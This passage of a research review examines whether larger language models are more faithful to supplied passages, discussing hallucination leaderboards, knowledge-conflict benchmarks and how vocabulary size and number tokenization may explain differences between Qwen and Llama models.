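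Hallucination rates rose for most models, and the models' ranking changed. Among the models that answered at least 95% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model from the same company, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b were all above 10%. These models reason in writing before they answer, and most of them are large.

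Results on the older, easier set of articles could be misleading. Flash-Lite's hallucination rate was 2.9% on the old articles and barely changed on the new ones. The rate for gpt-oss-120b was slightly lower on the old articles, at 2.4%, but at least quadrupled on the new ones. Vectara reports that models generally hallucinate more on longer and more complex articles, but the prompt changed too. The new prompt tells models to keep the summary within 20% of the original length and not to infer anything, so a model that draws a reasonable conclusion from the text now breaks an instruction.

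Size is probably not the reason for the high hallucination rates of some very large models. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.2 are also large, and their rates were close to Flash-Lite's. The old set contains an even better comparison, between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Both have 671B parameters, with 37B active at a time, and DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3's base model further training in reasoning. V3 had a hallucination rate of 3.9% and R1 14.3%. R1's summaries were a little shorter on average, so length can't explain the increase.

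Reasoning before answering doesn't always have this effect. On the old set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 4.4% without extended reasoning and 4.5% with it. GPT-5 did better with more reasoning, at 1.4% on its high setting and 4.9% on its minimal one. How a developer trains a model to reason seems to matter more than whether it reasons. On the new set, the comparison between Flash-Lite and the larger models reflects differences in size, in this training and between companies, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

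Vectara has a commercial interest in these results, because high hallucination rates among well-known models help advertise tools that detect hallucinations. One of its own models ranked fifth on the old list, with a rate of 0.9%. The company also wrote the scorer. It keeps the new articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the results on the same material.

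### Averages by size class

Another approach is to sort released models into size classes and compare their average scores. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, June 2026) does this as part of a benchmark for the German public sector. The team, from Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing and identity-document company, tested 39 models on ten German-language datasets. The tasks include summarising and answering questions. Some of the data are private, to reduce the chance that models saw them in training.

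| Size class | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Up to 20B | 0.61 |
| 20B to 70B | 0.76 |
| Above 70B | 0.81 |

The average scores rise with size, by 0.15 between the first two classes and 0.05 between the last two, but individual models' scores overlap a great deal across classes. Within the smallest class, scores range from 0.20 for SmolLM2 1.7B to 0.81 for Phi-4, a 14B model that did as well as the average model above 70B. Dalerci and colleagues conclude from their results as a whole that size alone is a poor predictor of quality.

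A few very weak models can lower an average considerably. If the smallest class held ten models, leaving out one with a score of 0.20 would raise the mean from 0.61 to 0.66. SmolLM2 was trained mainly on English text, so its low score on German documents may reflect language as much as size.

The classes are also too broad to locate the point where gains begin to shrink. Several of the other studies put it between 3B and 12B, a range entirely inside the smallest class. The increase from 0.61 to 0.76 could come entirely from models below 3B or reflect steady improvement up to 20B and beyond.

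Hallucination rates on Vectara's old articles varied widely among models of similar size. Among models with 7B to 9B parameters in the August 2025 table from Ecosyste.ms, GLM-4-9B had the lowest rate at 1.3% and Falcon 7B the highest at 29.9%. The others fell in between, including Qwen3 8B at 3.0%, Mistral 7B at 9.5% and the first Gemma 7B at 14.8%. That range is wider than the difference between the smallest and largest members of any family in the table above.

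Much of the spread comes from release dates. Llama 2 7B had a rate of 11.3%, Llama 3 8B 7.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 5.4%, with almost no change in size. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was even slightly lower than the 5.9% of Llama 2 70B. The average for a size class therefore depends heavily on which generations the testers include. If the small models in a comparison are older than the large ones, size will seem to matter more than it does, and if they are newer, a real benefit of size may not show.

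## Tests of whether models use, override or ignore a supplied passage

Because larger models can answer more questions from memory, some researchers control how the passage relates to what a model already knows. The table shows three kinds of passage for the question "When was the Eiger first climbed?", assuming the model knows the correct year, 1858.

| Passage | Example | Faithful response |
|---|---|---|
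| Contains the answer | "Climbers first reached the top of the Eiger in 1858." | 1858 |
| Contradicts what the model knows | "Climbers first reached the top of the Eiger in 1885." | 1885 |
| Lacks the answer | "The Eiger is 3,967 m high." | The passage doesn't give the date |

A model that answers from memory will be faithful when the passage contains the remembered answer and unfaithful when the passage contradicts or lacks it. A larger model's extra knowledge should therefore raise its scores in the first case and lower them in the other two, even if it reads passages no better than a small model does.

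### Passages that contain the answer

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (March 2026), Sanchit Pandey tried to remove the effect of memory. The study used 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions, which usually need one fact, and half from HotpotQA, which need several. Each model first answered without a passage. Pandey classed the questions it got right as "known" for that model and the rest as "unknown".

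The models then answered again, first with passages from a search program and then with an "oracle" passage that contained the text of the correct answer. Pandey found an oracle passage for 756 of the questions, and the table gives the percentage of exact matches on those.

| Model | Unknown, search results | Unknown, oracle passage | Known, search results | Known, oracle passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
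| SmolLM2 360M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

The 360M model answered only 11 questions correctly without a passage, so its last two figures mean little. The 7B model failed on 85% of the questions it couldn't answer without a passage, even when the passage it was given contained the answer. When given a passage, it also got 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Overall, oracle passages raised its accuracy by about 4 points and search results lowered it by about 3. Pandey concludes that models up to 7B are poor at using passages, and that reliable use may require larger models.

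Between 1.5B and 7B parameters, the score on unknown questions rose by about 2 points per doubling of model size. At that rate, a model would need roughly a million billion parameters to reach 50%, so something other than size is probably limiting the scores.

### Why the scores are so low

The oracle passages are the most likely cause. Pandey took them from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia and accepted any 100-word passage that contained the answer text. A sample that small would include the article a given question was based on about one time in fifty. Other articles sometimes give the same fact, but probably not for three quarters of the questions, so many passages must mention the answer without supporting it. For a question about who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, a passage on a different musical would qualify if it named Andrew Lloyd Webber.

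A faithful model should decline to answer from such a passage. Qwen 2.5 3B declined to answer that question, and the study counted this as a failure. Refusals make up 24% of the 7B model's failures. Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally, but reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed no model's result by more than a point. That check would not reveal the problem if it affects most of the passages.

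Some of the lost "known" answers may also reflect faithful behaviour. The search program's top five results contained the answer's text for only 16.3% of questions, and Pandey prompted the models to answer from the context. A model that gave up a remembered answer because the passages didn't support it was following instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because permission to ignore the context and rely on its own knowledge barely helped the 3B model in a smaller test. The model scored 12.5% with that permission, compared with 12.0% under the usual prompt and 19.5% with no passages.

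Exact match lowers the scores further because it rejects wordy answers. Accepting wordy and partial matches would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Questions counted as known if the model had answered them in exactly the right form, so a passage that only made its answers longer would look like a loss of knowledge.

The four models in the table also ran with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which can reduce accuracy. Pandey tested Llama 3.1 8B at higher precision on 200 questions, and search results lowered its score too, from 24.0% to 17.5%. This suggests that rounding isn't the only cause of the losses, but Pandey didn't test the 8B model with oracle passages.

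The comparison between the two models understates the benefit of size. Each model's unknown questions are the ones it failed, so the 7B model faced a harder set than the 1.5B model did.

Models of similar size do far better when the passage clearly supports the answer. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on passages with altered facts, so the model could seldom get the expected answer from memory. On SQuAD, a set of questions about single Wikipedia passages, its score rose from 11.1% without the passage to 68.3% with it. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts, it rose from 19.6% to 75.2%.

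Even small models can use a suitable passage. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Qwen3 0.6B answered 59.8% of SQuAD questions correctly, and the score rose to 79.3% at 8B and 92.9% at 32B. A language model judged the answers, so wordy answers didn't lose marks. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 32.3%, partly because it declined to answer 43% of the questions. Pandey's results therefore show that small models can perform very poorly with an unhelpful passage and a strict scorer, but not that they are generally unable to use passages.

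### How targeted training changes the picture

*RSAT*'s trained Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.946 for faithfulness, while a model of the same size scored 12.8% when given Pandey's oracle passages. The measures are very different, since a model can cite the right cells and still get the final answer wrong. *RSAT*'s models had also been trained on their task.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* uses a benchmark called PFaithBench, which pairs each question with two nearly identical passages, only one of which contains the necessary evidence. To make the insufficient version, the researchers replaced a needed passage or had a language model remove the answer, and two postgraduate students checked the rewritten passages. A model succeeds on a pair only if it answers correctly from the sufficient passage and declines to answer from the insufficient one, so a model that always answered or always declined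 would score zero.

The researchers trained four models on such pairs with reinforcement learning. When evidence was missing, a model gained a point for declining to answer and lost one for answering. When the evidence was sufficient, it gained a point for a correct answer, got nothing for a wrong one, and lost a point for declining. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model got right before and after this training.

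| Model | Questions needing several facts | Questions needing one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11.4 to 43.7 | 26.9 to 50.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.0 to 53.4 | 25.9 to 62.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.9 to 60.5 | 56.6 to 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 to 61.0 | 39.5 to 75.3 |

After training, the 1.7B model did slightly better on questions needing several facts than Qwen3 14B did without that training (41.9%). Scores also rose on a third collection that was not used in training, so the models had learned more than the quirks of the training questions. Within each family, larger models still did better after training. A small model can therefore score low because it has not been trained for the task, then score high after training, with both scores accurate.

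Training can also teach shortcuts that look like faithfulness. In another experiment, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* drew its sufficient training passages from one collection and its insufficient ones from another. Llama 3.1 8B apparently learned to recognise the collection. When all the insufficient training passages came from questions needing several facts, the model declined to answer 95.6% of such questions in the test, even though the passages supplied the evidence.

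### Passages that lack the answer

The table gives PFaithBench scores for models without this training, averaged over the benchmark's four sets of questions. The Qwen models answered without first writing out long reasoning.

| Size | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1B | 27.3 | 34.7 | 5.8 | – |
| 1.7–2B | 26.3 | 38.3 | – | 28.5 |
| 3–4B | 44.6 | 48.1 | 27.9 | – |
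| 8–9B | 50.6 | 52.5 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| 14B | 55.5 | – | – | – |
| 27–32B | 51.7 | 53.8 | – | 49.2 |
| 70B | – | – | 50.1 | – |

Both Qwen families improved little beyond 8B or 9B. But Gemma 2 gained more per doubling in size from 9B to 27B than from 2B to 9B, and Llama improved by nearly 17 points between 8B and 70B. These results don't show a single size at which gains level off across families.

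The Qwen3 plateau also hides two opposite trends, which appear when the halves of each pair are scored separately.

| Qwen3 size | Correct answers, sufficient passage | Declined, insufficient passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 55.0% | 51.7% |
| 1.7B | 53.5% | 51.8% |
| 4B | 63.1% | 72.7% |
| 8B | 64.2% | 81.6% |
| 14B | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| 32B | 78.2% | 66.2% |

Qwen3 32B scored 14 points higher than the 8B model at answering from good evidence, but 15 points lower at declining to answer when evidence was missing. A combined score can therefore stay flat even when both abilities change substantially. A plausible cause of the drop is that larger models remember more from training. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* found that, in most model families, larger models more often gave the original answer after the evidence for it had been removed.

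Llama 3.1 was an exception to this trend, declining to answer for 51.3% of the insufficient passages at 8B and 70.8% at 70B. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) also found that larger models in a family did better when the passage lacked the answer, with Llama 3.1 70B 10.3 points ahead of the 8B model. The benchmark has 4,900 questions, and its results cover models released up to September 2024.

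Whether a model reasons before answering can matter more than its size. When Qwen3 32B wrote out its reasoning first, it answered 56.4% of the questions whose passages were insufficient, up from 33.8%, and its PFaithBench score fell from 51.7 to 35.1. Reasoning also lowered the score of Qwen3.5 27B, from 53.8 to 34.6, but raised that of Qwen3.5 9B from 52.5 to 64.4. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* suggests that models may answer too readily partly because reinforcement learning for correct answers often treats declining as a mistake.

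### Passages that contradict what the model knows

FaithEval also contains 1,000 multiple-choice science questions with false passages. In one example, the question is why a tree branch floats on water, and according to the passage, wood is magnetic. Models are instructed to use only the passage, so the faithful answer is that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage, but gave the faithful answer only 47.5% of the time when given the false passages.

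Ming and colleagues concluded that larger models are not necessarily more faithful. The scores on these false passages, listed in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025), support this conclusion.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 66.5% (8B) | 60.5% (70B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 68.5% (8B) | 55.2% (70B) |
| Phi-3 | 75.7% (3.8B) | 60.8% (14B) |
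| Gemma 2 | 55.7% (9B) | 55.7% (27B) |
| Command R | 69.3% (35B) | 73.6% (104B) |

With 1,000 questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 points, and the drops for Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 are far larger. But the effect of model size depends on the type of passage. Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 8B model when the answer was missing and worse when the passage was false.

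PFaithBench is a more recent and better controlled comparison. It tests models on the same questions with a true passage and with a false one, and allows them to decline to answer. The columns for the false passage show how often the model gave the answer in the passage and how often it declined.

| Qwen3 size | Correct, true passage | Followed the false passage | Declined, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
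| 0.6B | 80.0% | 43.6% | 8.0% |
| 1.7B | 76.6% | 40.2% | 9.0% |
| 4B | 85.6% | 36.9% | 22.1% |
| 8B | 82.7% | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| 14B | 89.4% | 51.5% | 22.9% |
| 32B | 90.1% | 47.8% | 17.2% |

False passages were much harder at every size, but the largest models followed them at least as often as the smallest. Llama 3.1 showed no decline either, with 29.6% at 8B and 30.3% at 70B. FaithEval's results may differ because nearly all the models could answer its school science questions without a passage, whereas PFaithBench asks about less familiar facts. FaithEval's prompt for false passages also doesn't say that the model can decline to answer, so a model that doesn't follow the passage is more likely to answer from memory.

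When a model's answer doesn't match a false passage, the model may have misread the passage rather than overridden it. Zhang and colleagues measured the two errors separately on passages with altered facts. An ordinary system answered from memory in 13.6% of cases on MuSiQue and 16.4% on SQuAD, and took the wrong information from the passage in 5.2% and 7.1%. Methods that pushed the model towards the passage while it wrote reduced answers from memory to 7.3% and 9%, but raised reading errors to 14.3% and 16.4%. A larger model might well read more accurately and also override the passage more often, and a single accuracy score would combine the two effects.

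*Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictory passages lowered the performance of every model tested, except on tasks that required no knowledge. A test that only requires copying or extracting text could therefore miss a problem that appears when models must interpret it.

Users do not always want a model to follow a false passage. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues) gave models false evidence from clinical trials and asked them to compare treatments. A doctor would probably prefer a warning to a faithful summary of evidence that could harm a patient, but a model that refuses to repeat a dangerous error loses points for faithfulness.

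### False claims and irrelevant words

Models tend to favour words that have appeared in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant, a tendency called contextual entrainment. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured it in Cerebras-GPT models from 111M to 13B and Pythia models from 410M to 12B. The researchers placed a short text before an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The text could be a false claim that the capital is Munich, a related fact about the capital of France, an irrelevant fact about dolphins, or a random word such as "Telescope".

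For each text, they measured how much it raised the model's preference for a particular word in it:

$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \varnothing).$$

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token $t$ before converting its scores to probabilities. The second term is the logit without the added text. If $\Delta_t$ is 1, the token's odds have risen by a factor of about 2.7 relative to tokens whose scores haven't changed. The table shows the average increase for Cerebras-GPT.

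| Size | False claim | Related fact | Irrelevant fact | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 9.69 | 7.06 | 3.02 | 0.82 |
| 590M | 6.50 | 6.12 | 3.56 | 0.87 |
| 2.7B | 2.46 | 4.54 | 4.67 | 1.76 |
| 6.7B | 2.77 | 4.27 | 4.50 | 1.93 |
| 13B | 2.30 | 3.90 | 4.61 | 1.97 |

As models grew, the effect of false claims fell to a quarter of its original strength, while that of random words more than doubled. Kukreja and colleagues fitted power laws of the form $E(N) = aN^b$, where $E$ is the increase in the logit and $N$ is model size. The exponent was −0.33 for false claims and +0.22 for random words, so each doubling of size weakens the first effect by about 20% and strengthens the second by about 16%. Pythia showed the same trends, with exponents of −0.26 and +0.16.

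Most of the change in Cerebras-GPT occurred below 2.7B parameters, near the size at which other studies saw faithfulness level off. Pythia's response to false claims kept weakening, from 2.93 at 2.8B to 2.06 at 12B, so not every model family levels off near that size.

In Cerebras-GPT, about a third of the decline in the effect of false claims comes from a higher starting logit. Without any added text, the average logit of false answers such as Munich rose from 3.65 at 111M parameters to 6.19 at 13B, so the false claim raised it by less. Resistance to the claim still improved with model size, but by less than the fourfold reduction suggests.

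Kukreja and colleagues describe resistance to false claims as an improvement, and it helps a user who wants to know the real capital of Germany. But if the user asks for an answer based only on a text that says the capital is Munich, the faithful answer is Munich, and resistance makes a model less likely to give it. The study's prompts contain no such instruction, so its results don't show which answer a larger model would give if told to follow the text.

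Random words support no answer, so copying one would be unfaithful as well as useless. The larger models were not close to doing so: with a random word in front of the sentence, the correct answer's average lead over that word grew from 5.5 at 111M parameters to 8.2 at 13B. Irrelevant words influenced the larger models more, but these models' better knowledge of the answer outweighed that influence.

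### Do small models rely less on memory?

*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a small model to check a large one. The small model reads only the documents that the large one cited, and the system accepts the large model's answer if the two models' answers agree closely enough. The design assumes that small models rely less on memory than large ones, and the paper cites an earlier study to support this.

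Their own experiment tests a related property, sensitivity to the quality of the documents. Models from four families answered questions from sets of five documents that contained about 27%, 56% or 78% of the answers. As the documents improved, the smaller models' scores usually rose by a larger proportion of their starting values than those of the largest model in their family. But measuring gains this way favours weak models. A model that improves from 20% to 30% gains half its original score, while one that improves from 40% to 55% gains less than half, even though its absolute increase is larger. Hsu and colleagues also found that irrelevant documents misled small models more easily.

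Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested this more directly in *Memory vs. Context?* by giving 31 models a false statement followed by a question. For example, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for Poland's capital. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families and ranged from 124M to 32B parameters. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of answers from memory.

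Small models often followed the false statement because they didn't know the correct answer, so some of their apparent faithfulness comes from ignorance. Without the statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8B could not name the author of any book in the test. Average recall across all types of question rose from 13% to 53% between Pythia 160M and 12B. On world capitals, which most models above 1B knew, the correlation with size was still positive but weaker than on book authors (0.48 against 0.81).

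The wording of the question had a much larger effect than size did. Qwen3 14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time after the usual question, but 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Later training reduced remembered answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised them by 20.9 points in the instruction-trained version of Ministral-3. None of the prompts told the model to follow the false statement, so an answer from memory wasn't clearly a failure.

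The strength of the evidence also affects whether models follow it. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, every model followed it more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses this kind of difference to explain why two earlier studies disagreed. In one, which swapped names in existing passages, models kept to their memory 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. Comparisons of model size are hard to interpret if the studies use such different passages.

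Factors other than size also strengthen a model's reliance on memory. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, found that methods for making models more factual can make them overconfident in what they know and less faithful to the context. A developer who improves a model's knowledge without also training it to use documents could therefore make it less faithful, even if its size stays the same.

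### Records of an agent's past attempts

Supplied evidence can also be a record of what worked before. Some AI agents (systems in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task) save their past attempts and add the relevant ones to later prompts. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents use this material, comparing step-by-step records of successful attempts with short summaries of the lessons learned.

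They altered the material and checked whether the agent's performance changed. They removed the content of the records, shuffled the steps or substituted records of unrelated tasks. In the summaries, they changed key details, inserted irrelevant advice or replaced the text with meaningless symbols. This tests whether the evidence influences behaviour, while most of the other studies check whether the evidence supports an answer.

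In six Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B, changing the records had much more effect than changing the summaries. Larger models completed more tasks but were no more sensitive to changes in the summaries. Each model wrote its own summaries, so the larger ones should have had better advice. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast in much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

Part of the reason may be that many of the summaries were too vague to guide a decision, as Zhao and colleagues found, and that the models could answer some knowledge questions correctly without help. But in one system that used only summaries, removing them lowered the success rate, while replacing them with meaningless symbols barely changed it. The agents apparently benefited from having text in that part of the prompt, even when it contained no advice.

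## Pre-training data, vocabulary and training recipe as explanations

In the *RSAT* experiment, trained Qwen 2.5 models outperformed Llama 3 models by a wide margin at the small sizes but barely at the largest. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy suggest that the gap may come from differences in pre-training text or from Qwen's larger vocabulary (about 151,000 entries to Llama's 128,000), which they think gives it "more expressive capacity for structured JSON output". They tested neither idea, but their results cast doubt on the vocabulary explanation.

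### When Qwen's lead appears

The table gives Qwen's score first and Llama's second.

| Sizes | Faithfulness, prompt only | Faithfulness, after supervised fine-tuning | Answer F1, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B and 1B | 0.040, 0.008 | 0.149, 0.192 | 0.524, 0.537 |
| 3B and 3B | 0.040, 0.015 | 0.213, 0.269 | 0.592, 0.592 |
| 7B and 8B | 0.086, 0.006 | 0.234, 0.288 | 0.619, 0.647 |

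Qwen scored higher than Llama with only a prompt, though every score was below 0.1. Llama was ahead at all three sizes after supervised fine-tuning, and Qwen's large lead appeared only during reinforcement learning. The vocabularies were the same throughout, so an explanation based on vocabulary would have to account for the lead changing twice.

Llama's lead after fine-tuning may not be meaningful. It had lower parsimony scores, which means it cited more cells per step and was more likely to get a match by chance. Still, there is no sign that Qwen did better at that stage.

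Differences in how often the models produce valid JSON are a weaker explanation for the faithfulness gap. After reinforcement learning, 99.8% of Qwen 1.5B's outputs and 97.2% of Llama 1B's were valid JSON. If the invalid outputs scored zero for faithfulness, excluding them would narrow the gap between the two models only from 0.367 to 0.355. At 3B, the rates of valid output differ by 0.6 percentage points, while the faithfulness scores differ by 0.211.

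Llama was worse than Qwen at citing cells that DeBERTa accepted as support for its steps, but its answers were at least as good as Qwen's at every size, so it was not worse at reading tables in general.

Part of this may be due to chance in one training run. After reinforcement learning, Llama 3B was still citing too many cells, with a parsimony score of 0.865, against 0.967 for the 1B model and 1.000 for the 8B. Over-citing lowers faithfulness, as the runs without the parsimony reward showed. With another random seed, Llama 3B might not have over-cited.

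All three Llama models share a tokenizer, so vocabulary alone can't explain why their scores doubled between 1B and 8B. It could explain why the gap to Qwen closed only if a larger vocabulary helped small models much more than large ones, but research on vocabulary size suggests the opposite.

### The cost of a large vocabulary in a small model

With a larger vocabulary, a tokenizer needs fewer tokens for the same text, so a model gets through more text for the same amount of computation. The cost is a bigger embedding table and more candidates to score at every step. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, combined both effects in an estimate of training cost:

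$$C \approx 6\,(N_{\text{nv}} + Vd)\,H\,f(V).$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N_{\text{nv}}$ the number of parameters outside the vocabulary, $V$ the vocabulary size and $d$ the number of values the model stores for each token. $H$ is the amount of training text in characters, and $f(V)$ is the number of tokens per character. As $V$ grows, $f(V)$ falls more and more slowly, while $Vd$ rises in proportion to $V$. For a given compute budget, some vocabulary size gives the lowest prediction error. Above that size, many tokens appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn them well.

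Tao and colleagues trained models with 33M to 1.13B non-vocabulary parameters and vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 entries. Extrapolating from these results, they predict that the best vocabulary size is 37,000 to 43,000 entries for a 3B model, 60,000 to 67,000 for a 7B model and 212,000 to 231,000 for a 70B model.

These predictions assume that training text grows in step with model size. Companies train small models on far more text than that, which raises the optimal vocabulary size. When Tao and colleagues accounted for how much text each model was trained on, all but one of the released models they examined had a smaller vocabulary than the predicted optimum. Their law therefore doesn't imply that 128,000 entries are too many for a small Llama, and it is compatible with some benefit from 151,000.

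That benefit would probably be tiny. On their fitted curve, expanding the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 entries shortens a text by 9%, but expanding it from 128,000 to 151,000 shortens the text by only 0.5%. Llama's smallest model has 1.23 billion parameters, according to the copy of Meta's description in Replicate's *Model Information*. About 260 million of them are in the embedding table. Giving the model Qwen's vocabulary would add about 47 million parameters, increasing the total by 4%.

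Tao and colleagues also tested their predictions on models with 2.87B non-vocabulary parameters. In the longest of these runs, expanding the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 entries raised the average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning from 50.3 to 51.6. Faithfulness is a different measure, but if a vocabulary about a third larger added 1.3 points on these tests, one 18% larger is unlikely to add 21 points to faithfulness.

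A large vocabulary also takes up the largest share of parameters in small models. In the 400M-scale models of *Leviathan* (2026), the embedding table's share rose from 20% with 50,000 entries to 50% with 200,000. Gemma 3's 262,000 entries take up 302M parameters in the 1B model, or 30% of the total, but only 5% in the 27B. Gemma 3 1B did poorly on FACTS Grounding even with this large vocabulary. The result is weak evidence that a large vocabulary does harm, because the 1B model also had less training text and a shorter context than the other Gemma 3 models.

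More controlled experiments have found small effects of vocabulary size. Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu (2026), in *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, trained the same network with vocabularies of 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 entries. The models needed 1.399, 1.387 and 1.397 bits, respectively, to encode a byte of text, where fewer is better. The largest vocabulary did slightly worse than the middle one, despite adding 0.8 billion parameters. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps and the differences are below 1%, so the ranking is uncertain.

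When a larger vocabulary improves prediction, which words improve may matter more for grounded generation than the average gain. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) raised a small model's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 entries while holding the training data fixed. Overall prediction error fell slightly, almost entirely because the model got better at predicting the 2,500 most common words. On the 20,000 rarest words, the average loss rose from 11.2 to 13.4. Tables contain many uncommon names, so a larger vocabulary could even hurt there, although a model can copy a name it would never have predicted.

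The experiment closest to the conjecture is in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes pre-training Llama 3.2 1B, one of *RSAT*'s models, on Arabic with new tokenizers. Increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 entries cut the number of tokens per word on Arabic text from 1.37 to 1.10, but the shorter sequences did not necessarily improve scores on Arabic tests.

*Over Tokenized Transformer Vocabulary Is Generally Worth Scaling*, by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, also gives evidence for larger vocabularies. It separated the vocabulary a model reads with from the one it writes with, and found that enlarging the reading vocabulary lowered prediction error at every model size. This doesn't support the conjecture, which is about writing JSON. Lower prediction error also doesn't always raise benchmark scores. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that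 adding entries for short token sequences kept reducing prediction error, while some benchmark scores levelled off or fluctuated.

Vocabulary can matter a lot when a tokenizer fits the text badly. In *Scaling Laws or Threshold Effects*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) expanded the vocabularies of Qwen models for Mongolian, Tibetan and Uyghur, which the original tokenizer splits into many fragments. Performance first fell, then rose once they had added about 9,000 tokens. *RSAT*'s English tables are unlikely to cause this kind of problem for Qwen or Llama.

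### How the tokenizers split numbers

Two vocabularies of the same size can split a text differently. Qwen gives each digit its own token, while Llama 3 has a token for every number of one, two or three digits, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes. Llama 3.1 8B divides longer numbers into groups of three from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so the year 1865 becomes "186" and "5". Gemma 3 splits numbers into digits, as Qwen does. Llama's number tokens take up 1,110 entries, less than 1% of its vocabulary, so the way a tokenizer splits numbers barely affects the size of its vocabulary.

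An *RSAT* citation consists of a row number and a column number, so the rule for splitting digits into tokens changes what the model has to learn. Suppose a step should cite row 14, column 2. Qwen writes the row as two tokens, "1" and "4", while Llama writes "14" as one. If Qwen assigns more probability to 15 during supervised fine-tuning, the training signal reinforces the "1" and corrects only the second digit. For Llama, 14 and 15 are separate tokens, so predicting 15 is no closer to correct than predicting 87. Adding a few thousand vocabulary entries for rare words would not affect this citation.

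Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested this idea on three-digit addition. They trained small networks from scratch and separately varied how the question and the answer were split into tokens. Networks that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, however the question was split. Networks that had to write the whole number at once were less reliable.

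The pattern is less tidy for their best networks. Accuracy was 100% with digits on both sides, 85.3% with whole numbers on both sides, and 98.6% and 98.9% in the two mixed versions. So writing whole numbers did these networks little harm when the question was in digits.

The way a model splits numbers into tokens can also affect accuracy in much larger models. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits. Both models normally group digits in threes from the left. Inserting commas forced them to group from the right, which lines up the hundreds, tens and units of the numbers being added. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. The gain was about 22 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4, which is presumably larger than GPT-3.5.

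*RSAT* shows a similar pattern, with a disadvantage for Llama that disappears at the largest model size. Digit splitting is a better candidate explanation for this pattern than total vocabulary, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

*RSAT* numbers rows from zero, so the first ten have one-digit numbers, which both tokenizers treat alike. The prompt shows each row's number, so Llama could copy "14" as a single token, which might even be easier than copying two tokens. Columns have no printed numbers, and a model has to count them. But most tables probably have ten columns or fewer, which need only one-digit numbers.

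The timing doesn't fit either. Supervised fine-tuning corrects each digit separately, but Llama was ahead at that stage. Qwen took the lead during reinforcement learning, which grades the whole output. Baeumel and colleagues leave that kind of training outside their argument.

Researchers rarely report how their models split numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned the method, while 83 compared models that split numbers differently without saying so.

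### Pre-training text and distilled models

The other half of the conjecture is harder to test because Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy don't say which differences in pre-training data they mean. Meta's description of the Llama 3.2 data, in Replicate's copy, is "a new mix of publicly available online data", which doesn't indicate how many tables or JSON files it contained.

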